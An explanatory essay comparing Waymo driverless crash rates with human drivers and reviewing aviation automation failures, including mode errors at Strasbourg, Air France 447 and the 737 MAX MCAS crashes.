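Such cases were probably a minority. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes. Across all companies, they identified 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes. The automated car was the striking vehicle in only three of these, but they judged that it was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, they thought the automated car might be mainly responsible even though it had not struck the other vehicle.

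These judgements rely on the operators' written accounts. When Jang's language model read them, it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which point-of-contact data showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, because it tended to adopt the operator's framing. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end ratio. People may read more critically than the model did, but their judgements were based on the same kind of text.

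Journalists who reviewed the reports also found mostly other people's errors. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and notes that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* covers an earlier batch of 45 and identifies a crash in Austin as the one most clearly Waymo's fault. The car's front left wheel had come off, a failure unrelated to the software.

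### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have made similar comparisons since 2023. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo's *New Study* (2025) announced a follow-up that split the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction, compared with human drivers, in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

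Waymo now updates these figures on a public web page. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. They had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 percent fewer with cyclists. The extra mileage seems to have settled the question about cyclists, which three crashes were too few to answer.

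The breakdown by crash type resembles the IIHS one. Waymo would expect human drivers to have 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and its cars had 15. It would expect human drivers to have 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and its cars had 88. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those it would expect from human drivers.

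Unlike IIHS, Waymo weights its human benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds crashes to allow for unreported injuries. In San Francisco, the resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Unreported crashes can explain only a small part of that gap, since allowing for them raises the rate by a little under half. Most of the rest probably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on busy central streets instead of across the whole urban area. Weighting by location is reasonable, but it makes the size of the reduction in crashes in San Francisco depend heavily on how Waymo models human drivers. IIHS used a simpler benchmark and still found a large reduction.

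### Beside the forecasts

A reduction of 68 percent falls between the two forecasts of about a third and 94 percent, but it doesn't properly test either. Both forecasts are for roads on which every vehicle drives itself. Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers, and in 54 of the 64 crashes the researchers did not think the Waymo was the main contributor. Some of those crashes would presumably not have happened if the other vehicle had been automated too. The 68 percent figure also accounts for new crashes, which the forecasts leave out, and the IIHS sample includes many minor crashes of a kind the 2005–07 survey excluded.

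Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, and its record supports the industry's reply that designers need not copy human choices. The record does not refute the estimate of a third, because that estimate was for cars that do copy those choices.

Waymo's 95 percent reduction in serious injuries resembles the old 94 percent figure only by coincidence, and does not show that the forecast came true. The 94 percent was a share of crashes, most of which injured nobody seriously.

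The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a sober, attentive driver. People also drive older cars, although that seems to matter less. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90 percent fewer than recent models driven by people.

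### Empty cars, freeways and other operators

Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so part of the reduction in injury crashes is not due to better driving. In one of Jang's comparisons, 28 percent of driverless crashes involved an injury, against 66 percent of crashes with human drivers. The figure was 44 percent for driverless crashes with a passenger on board, so empty cars explained about two fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes. This is good reason to think empty seats account for only a small part of the overall improvement.

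Driverless taxis add traffic when they drive empty. If their crash rate is 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, they would have to cover about three times the distance of the car trips they replace before the total number of crashes rose. If they replace bus rides or walking, most of their crashes add to the total, because those trips involve few car crashes.

Neither comparison covers freeways, where human drivers in the IIHS study area had 22 percent of their police-reported crashes. Waymo has since begun to use freeways but says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Driverless cars can fail there in unfamiliar ways. Platform Aeronaut reproduces a federal report of a freeway crash in which a Waymo spun round and came to rest across two lanes. The car then tried twice to drive itself off the freeway, and in the process hit an "Oversized Load" sign on a stopped truck.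 According to analysts cited in Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

All the rates are for Waymo alone. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, and the researchers judged its cars to be the likely main contributor to a crash slightly more often than Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether 41 crashes was a lot for the distance driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". He added that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Crash data also leave out errors that don't cause a collision, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

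### Fatal crashes and the rule of three

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but fatal crashes are so rare that finding none means little until the distance is very large.

Statisticians use a shortcut for such cases called the rule of three. Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

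e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = 2.996, and *r* is about 3/*n*.

With 50 million miles and no fatal crashes, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is 3 divided by 50 million, or 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national figure of about one death per 100 million miles, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a rate nearly three times the human one. At the human rate, a fleet would have an average of 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and a one in three chance of having none. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to rule out being worse than human drivers.

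Waymo has since driven about twice that distance, but people have died in crashes that involved its cars. There have been at least three such crashes:

- In San Francisco, a speeding vehicle ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in one of the other cars. Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, reported that this was the first fatal crash in the US to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Humanoid Liability, an incident tracker, dates it to 19 January 2025.
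- In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo. Another driver then hit the rider and fled, as Boing Boing (2025) reports. Waymo's account, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, is that its car was signalling a right turn and slowing for a pedestrian.
- In Dallas, on 7 August 2026, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, according to Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. The Waymo was in the opposite lane, as the police told it in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

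Two of these happened before the end of June 2026, within the 271 million miles. At the human rate of 2.2, that distance would produce about six fatal crashes. The chance of seeing two or fewer at that rate is about 6 percent, which suggests but does not quite establish that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo's percentages imply only three crashes with a serious injury or death over the whole distance, so there can hardly have been more than three fatal ones. If there were three, the chance of seeing that few or fewer at the human rate rises to 15 percent. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

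By these accounts, another driver or rider set off each of the three crashes. A fair comparison could leave them out of Waymo's total only if it also left out the same kind of crash for human drivers. The human rate of 2.2 includes such crashes, for example when a speeding car hits someone waiting at a red light.

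## Mode errors in airliner cockpits

Airlines automated much of the pilot's work decades before driverless taxis existed, and they kept pilots in the cockpit to supervise the automation. Aviation therefore has a long record of errors that arise when people and automation work together. Crash statistics for cars with nobody at the wheel can't show these errors.

The autoflight system of a modern airliner, which includes the autopilot and the automatic throttle, can carry out nearly every function of a normal flight. Pilots control it by choosing modes, which are settings that determine what the system controls and which target it steers toward. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a collection of studies for NASA, describes the arrangement on the Boeing 737-300. On a panel of knobs and buttons, the pilot can dial in a single target, such as a heading or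 an altitude, and press the button for a suitable mode. On a separate keyboard, the pilot can enter a whole route, with altitudes and speeds, for the aircraft to follow. The pilot can change altitude in at least five ways. In vertical speed mode, for example, the aircraft climbs or descends at a chosen number of feet per minute. In level change mode, it climbs or descends to a chosen altitude while holding a chosen airspeed.

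Some mode changes happen without any action by the pilot. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches from climbing to holding that altitude. If the pilot has selected a climb so steep that the aircraft is losing too much speed, the system switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode, and the rate of climb may change sharply. A few letters on an instrument in front of each pilot show the new mode. To know what the aircraft will do next, the pilot has to read those letters together with the targets on the panel and the route on another screen, and know how the modes interact.

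Mode errors happen when a person loses track of which mode is on. Woods and Sarter, who set out the idea of automation surprises with Charles Billings, use that broader term when the autoflight system does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did. A mode error can lead to a surprise, but so can a change that nobody selected. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew does not fully understand the system, and the displays give weak feedback. Crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's movement, for instance when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to respond.

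### Strasbourg, January 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the crew accepted a late change of approach after the controller told them that the one they had intended, from the other direction, would mean waiting for three departures. Radar guidance to the start of the new approach left them to one side of the final track, so they had little time to line up with the runway, lower the wheels and flaps, and begin the descent, at night and in cloud.

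On the A320, pilots set the descent with one knob, and a button switches it between two modes. The number they select is an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode and a rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode. Both numbers appear in the same small window. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus A320-111* describes the window before and after Airbus changed it.

| Mode | Window in 1992 | What it commands | Window after the change |
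|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | −3.3 | Descend at 3.3 degrees | −3.3 |
| Vertical speed | −33 | Descend at 3,300 feet per minute | −3300 |

The two commands are very different:

descent rate = ground speed × tan(path angle)

At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet per minute over the ground, so an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 820 feet per minute. The published approach required roughly 800. At the same ground speed, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute is a slope of about 13 degrees.

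The captain had mentioned 3.3 degrees when briefing the approach. The aircraft began its descent in the right place, but at 3,300 feet per minute. After about 30 seconds the captain remarked that the crew needed to watch the descent, and about 15 seconds later the aircraft hit the mountain. It had lost almost 2,400 feet, compared with about 600 at the correct rate.

According to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993), the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, but the investigators could not establish how the number got there. The Commission's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls it "quite probable" that the crew forgot to switch modes, failed to switch properly, or mechanically dialled in the number from the briefing. In the last case, they might have known which mode was on, which would make the error a slip rather than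 a mode error. The Commission thought a fault in the control panel "very improbable" but could not exclude it. Months after the crash, the control panel of another A320 turned out to have corrupted a number on its way to the autopilot.

Mode confusion is the most likely explanation, but nobody has proved it. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists two earlier incidents with the same type of aircraft that make it more plausible. In July 1988, an A320 approaching Gatwick was in vertical speed mode when its crew intended a three-degree path, and it almost landed three miles short. In June 1990, a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error after descending well below the proper path. Two occurrences before Strasbourg are enough to call this an error mode, and they gave the designers a warning.

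Whatever caused the wrong setting, neither pilot noticed the steep descent. The Commission of Investigation found that they had skipped many of the required call-outs, spoken little to each other, and concentrated on lining up with the runway. The captain had only 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. The Commission also criticised the displays, which suited normal flight but did too little to alert a crew to a wrong setting, much as Bainbridge had warned.

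Better discipline would have helped, but the Commission of Investigation did not want to rely on it. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission argued that checks between two pilots could be disrupted however well trained they were. It recommended an unambiguous number in the window, and asked regulators to allow for likely human error when approving a cockpit. It also complained that all new airliners showed their modes in small letters and numbers that a pilot had to look at directly and decode.

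The aircraft also lacked a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain. The FAA says about 95 percent of the aircraft covered by the international standard had one. France did not require the system, and Air Inter had decided against it after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms. The airline had started buying improved equipment for its A320s but had not begun installing it. Flight International reports that a court later acquitted Bernard Ziegler, Airbus's former chief engineer, of charges relating to the aircraft's design. In 2006 the FAA added requirements to its autoflight rules to minimise crew errors and confusion about what the system is doing.

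### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Around the time of the crash, Nadine Sarter and David Woods were studying how well pilots understood these systems. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. An earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots had found that about 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft still encountered surprises, and about 20 percent said there were modes and features they did not understand. The 737 pilots gave similar ratings.

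Sarter and Woods also asked for examples. They received 28 reports of modes changing without a command, most often from vertical speed to level change. Another nine concerned aircraft that failed to begin a programmed descent at the planned point. A further 54 reports arose because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another. Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and the questionnaire asked for surprises, so these figures show what kinds of problem occurred but not how often.

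Twenty pilots then flew an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had line experience on the aircraft, and six were about to finish their training for it. Each flew with an instructor who played the other pilot and the air traffic controller. The experimenters built in situations that pilots in the survey had reported trouble with, and asked questions at quiet moments.

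Routine tasks such as changing the route caused few problems. Unusual situations and questions about the modes were much harder.

| What the pilot had to know | Pilots who knew it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle when abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Which two main mode indications appear during the take-off run | 5 |
| The height below which go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 5 |
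| All three ways of leaving approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 |
| How the system holds its speed while descending along a computed path | 9 |

The abandoned take-off shows how a mode error could arise. During take-off, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes them forward again unless someone has disconnected it. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Whether pulling them back cuts the power for good therefore depends on the mode. Sixteen pilots described a procedure that left out the disconnection, although three of them noticed the omission when the experimenters asked about it. The pilots were only describing what they would do, and some might have held the levers back by hand in a real emergency.

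The pilots also made errors during the simulated flight. Five of the six trainees, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots, forgot at least once to engage a mode that would achieve a new target they had entered. Eight of the 20 selected approach mode without first lowering the altitude setting on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. When the experimenters cut off the beam that guides the descent to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice. They were looking at the right instrument, but the only sign was that some markings had disappeared from it.

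The study probably overstates how often such errors would get past a real crew, because the instructor was not there to catch them. On the other hand, the pilots knew they were being watched, and they were questioned when they had time to think. The results are good evidence that qualified pilots had gaps in their knowledge, but much weaker evidence about how often those gaps lead to danger. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, later studied the Airbus A320 in simulations of complete flights. They argue that when pilots are unaware of what the automation is doing and will do next, it is not simply a pilot problem.

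### Doing the wrong thing and missing what the system does

Selecting 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees is an error of commission, in which a person does something wrong. Sarter and Woods use "error of omission" to mean a failure to intervene when the system is doing something undesirable. With a simple device such as an early word processor, nothing goes wrong until the user presses a key. An autoflight system can keep running long after the crew's last instruction and change modes during that time, so a crew can get into trouble by doing nothing.

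Sarter and Woods describe an Indian Airlines A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in February 1990. When an A320 came within 200 feet of its target altitude, the autopilot entered a phase called altitude acquisition. If a pilot selected a lower altitude during that phase, the aircraft went into open descent mode, in which the engines idle and the nose drops to maintain speed. The pilot at Bangalore apparently did this without knowing that the phase had begun, and so had no reason to check for a new mode. The crew found out ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to regain power. Pilots could enter open descent mode in two other ways, one of which was to pull the speed knob while a different mode was on.

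Many pilots still find this kind of interaction hard to explain. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed answers from 178 airline pilots who each read three short scenarios and suggested causes. In one scenario, a controller changes the assigned altitude just as the autopilot begins to capture the old one, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. Of the pilots who read it, 49 percent gave only correct explanations. The figure was 83 percent for a scenario in which the aircraft overshoots a radio beam after a sharp turn, which could equally happen when flying by hand. It was 21 percent for one in which the aircraft misses a height restriction in a computed descent.

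Flying experience made no detectable difference to these scores, although in the simulator experienced pilots had been much better at remembering to engage a mode. Practice seems to teach pilots how to operate the system, but not necessarily why it behaves as it does. Mauro and colleagues want training that explains what each mode controls, where its data and targets come from, and what it will do when it reaches a target.

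*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examines how surprises begin in ordinary service, using reports that US airline crews filed with a confidential reporting system in 2012. Trippe and Mauro found 234 reports in which the automation had surprised the pilots, and identified the trigger in 213 of those.

- Pilots' own actions set off 66 percent, and a fault or other behaviour of the autoflight system or another aircraft system set off 24 percent.
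- In about half of the cases that began with a pilot's action, the pilot was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control.
- In 64 percent of all 234 cases, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed.
- When the aircraft strayed from its course, air traffic control noticed before the pilots did in 63 percent of cases.

Most of these events began with an error of commission that the crew did not notice, which let the aircraft deviate from its intended path. More than half happened during arrival or approach, when controllers change their instructions most often and pilots have the least spare attention. Only ten cases involved a crew surprised by a mode change itself rather than by what the aircraft did as a result.

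Reports like these miss an unknown number of errors. In 1996 an FAA team examined accident and incident reports and found incorrect settings in 28 percent of them and a lack of mode awareness in only 6 percent. According to Gawron, the team suggested that the second figure was low because people find it hard to report what they were not aware of.

### Safer flying with new kinds of error

Fatal accidents per flight became far rarer over the decades in which airlines adopted this automation. Not all of that improvement is due to automation, because engines, weather forecasting, training and air traffic control also improved. But the decline shows that mode errors did not make flying more dangerous overall. Trippe and Mauro write about what goes wrong with automation, but still call its effect "largely positive" because it has greatly reduced errors from fatigue and made navigation more precise.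 Woods and Sarter likewise report that most breakdowns between crew and automation have no significant consequences.

The benefit is easier to see for a single device, the ground proximity warning. In the five years before 1975, US aviation had an average of 2.8 accidents a year in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. Airlines there installed the warning between mid-1974 and the end of 1976. The FAA counted three such accidents in total from 1979 to 1989. Other changes may have contributed, but in at least 35 confidential reports filed between 1983 and 1991, crews said that the warning had prevented an accident. The device adds a check but leaves the flying to the crew, and it has no target to set, so there is little that a pilot can set wrongly. The main new error it introduces is the false alarm, which is why Air Inter did not install it.

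Mode errors still occur. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 crashed while landing at San Francisco, after the pilot unintentionally switched off the automatic control of airspeed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had mismanaged the descent and monitored their speed poorly. According to Gawron's summary of the findings, the board also found that complex autoflight systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately, had contributed to the crash by making a mode error more likely.

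Aviation is an encouraging precedent for the forecast about cars, because flying became much safer even though automation introduced a new kind of crash. But the people supervising that automation were experts. Woods and Sarter argue that poorly designed cockpit automation does so little harm largely because pilots learn to work around it. Airline pilots train on each type of aircraft, fly in pairs, and have a controller following them on radar. A motorist supervising an automated car usually has none of these safeguards, and at motorway speed has much less time than the 45 seconds that were too short at Strasbourg.

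## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

At Strasbourg the autopilot most likely followed the setting the crew had given it. Three later crashes began with false sensor readings, which the automation handled badly. The automation disconnected on an Air France Airbus in 2009, while on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, it kept working and pushed the nose down. Both manufacturers relied on pilots to recognise the fault and recover, which is the backup form of the perfect-driver assumption.

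### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. It hit the sea a few hours later, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down. The BEA, the French accident investigator, published its findings in *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

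The A330 gets its airspeed from three pitot probes, heated tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. In cloud at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes faster than the heaters could clear them. Such blockages usually last a minute or two. The measured speeds no longer matched, so the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand.

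At the same time, the flight controls lost their stall protection. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In what Airbus calls normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Without reliable airspeed readings, the controls switched to alternate law, in which the aircraft can stall and the pilots get only a warning.

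| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying takes over and raises the nose while correcting a roll. The speed on the left display falls from about 275 knots to 60. |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and mentions alternate law. |
| 31 s | The left display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet. |
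| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and continues to raise the nose. |
| About 1 min | All three speeds agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2 min 10 s | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
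| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea. |

Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. Pilots were to set a known nose angle and thrust, neither of which depends on the pitot probes, and then work out which airspeed readings were false. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure. A computer could in principle have held that angle and thrust, but the design left this to the crew.

The stall warning stopped because of a rule meant to prevent false alarms. Angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. By the time the captain returned, the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the speed measurements had failed again. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. Anyone relying on the warning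 would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. This may help explain why the crew never recovered, but it cannot explain why the aircraft stalled, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot which way to steer, was also misleading. The bars vanished when the measured airspeeds disagreed and reappeared whenever enough of them matched. About 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, they were guiding the pilot to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, and later at 1,400. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but the crew never did.

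### Little practice at altitude

At cruising altitude, an airliner flies close to a stall. According to the BEA, an A330 flying at 80 percent of the speed of sound is only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack, or roughly 40 knots, from the stall warning. Flight 447 lost about 50 knots in its first half minute of manual flight.

The autopilot maintains that margin on almost every flight. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, the phases in which airline pilots do most of their manual flying. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, but they flew the exercise at low altitude, saw no failure messages, and knew what was coming. Air France pilots told the BEA that the exercise involved little or no surprise.

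The pilots were no better prepared for a stall. Type training covered the first signs of a stall at low altitude, and recurrent training did not cover stalls again. The simulators could not reproduce a fully developed stall because nobody had the flight data to program one. The training manual even described practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as superfluous because the aircraft had protections, which Flight 447 lost along with the autopilot.

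The BEA lists high-altitude exercises in the captain's earlier training but not in either co-pilot's, so the co-pilots may have had little skill of this kind to lose.

Some experimental evidence on which skills fade comes from *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, who studied how prolonged use of automation affects manual flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, removed automation in stages, and counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the required speed, altitude or course.

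The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work". The results suggested that pilots may keep these skills better if they stay actively engaged while the automation is flying.

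The sample was small, and because the researchers tested the pilots only once, they could not measure how much skill each had lost. The experiment is better evidence about which skills are weak in pilots who use automation than about whether automation weakened them. Its results fit much of what went wrong on flight 447, where the crew failed to connect the missing speeds with the right procedure and then to diagnose the stall. Raising the nose so far was instead a handling error. According to NASA slides on the experiment, hand-eye skills persist without practice "if once well-learned", but the co-pilots had probably never learned this one well.

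### How MCAS worked

Boeing's 737 MAX updated an aircraft that regulators first approved in 1967. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of the new engines led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with earlier 737s. The engines tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail, to lower the nose.

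The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described how the system worked in a report of September 2019, the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*:

1. MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose.
3. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
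4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they let go, MCAS lowered the nose again.

This made sense as long as the measurement was correct. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS acted on one without checking it against the other. If that sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS never moved the stabiliser back, and it started again whenever the pilots stopped trimming. Small shortfalls in their corrections could add up. For example, if MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots undo only 2, the stabiliser is 0.5*n* degrees out of position after *n* rounds. After five rounds it is 2.5 degrees out, the same as after one uncorrected MCAS movement.

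The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, traces the development of MCAS. Boeing first wanted the system for tight turns at high speed, then extended it because the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed during flight testing. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that MCAS went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". Boeing reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept the original rating, but some of the documents it gave the FAA still described the earlier version.

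The approval process also made the weakness easy to miss. For an updated aircraft, the FAA examined the changes and anything they affected. MCAS was new, but the angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. The danger came from the sensors' effect on MCAS, which the rules did not require anyone to examine.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which is the 737's stall warning. The speed and altitude displays on the two sides showed different values. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. It later lowered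 the nose more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few of these movements.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees, almost 60 more than the right. MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, and the captain only partly corrected the movement. After MCAS did this a second time, the crew used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling the column back to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, the electric motor was apparently working again. The pilots made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again.

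### Four seconds to respond

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS operated when it should not. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately use trim to remove the extra force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

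The assumed response time was four seconds, one to recognise the fault and three to react. FAA guidance used these figures to tell test pilots how long to wait before correcting a fault, but manufacturers seem to have treated them as a prediction of what airline pilots would do. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second:

- in 4 seconds, 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees
- in 10 seconds, 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 degrees

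Boeing expected pilots to have little trouble overcoming the first of these. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies to support the four seconds. The three-second reaction time dated back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events they expected. Test pilots are also waiting for a particular fault, unlike a crew on an ordinary flight.

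Boeing checked its assumptions in a simulator, including an MCAS movement to the system's full limit, but it produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose drop. The test included no false angle-of-attack reading, so the column didn't shake and the pilots got no warning that the speed or altitude readings disagreed. On both accident flights, the shaking and both warnings began before MCAS did anything.

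The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once might affect pilots' responses. Each alarm pointed to a different problem, and the crews had no tool for deciding which to deal with first. The NTSB compared this with flight 447, where failure messages had not helped the crew to identify the blocked probes. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for. But MCAS stopped when they trimmed, and it started again later, so the movement may not have looked like a runaway stabiliser.

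### How much the pilots explain

Pilot error explains a large part of the Air France crash. Most of the causes the BEA lists are things the crew did or failed to do. The aircraft was flying normally when the autopilot disconnected, and all three airspeed readings had returned within about a minute. If the pilot flying had kept the nose near where it was, the flight would probably have continued.

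The BEA also looked at 17 events in which other crews had lost reliable airspeed readings at altitude. Those crews found the situation hard to analyse too. They rarely turned to the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many thought the stall warning was false. Trained pilots therefore commonly failed to recognise the fault. The crew of flight 447 presumably differed from the others in how far and how long they held the nose up.

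This kind of accident can also happen without a highly automated cockpit. In 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 forgot to switch on their pitot probe heating. The probes iced over, the displayed speed rose, and the crew mistook the stall warning for the shaking that can occur at very high speed. They slowed down, stalled and crashed. This kind of error is older than the A330, although the A330's automation had made practice at hand-flying rarer.

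The Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed had flown with the same fault on its previous flight, under different pilots. After MCAS had moved the stabilizer several times, the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Pilots could therefore save the aircraft even when they did not know what was wrong with it.

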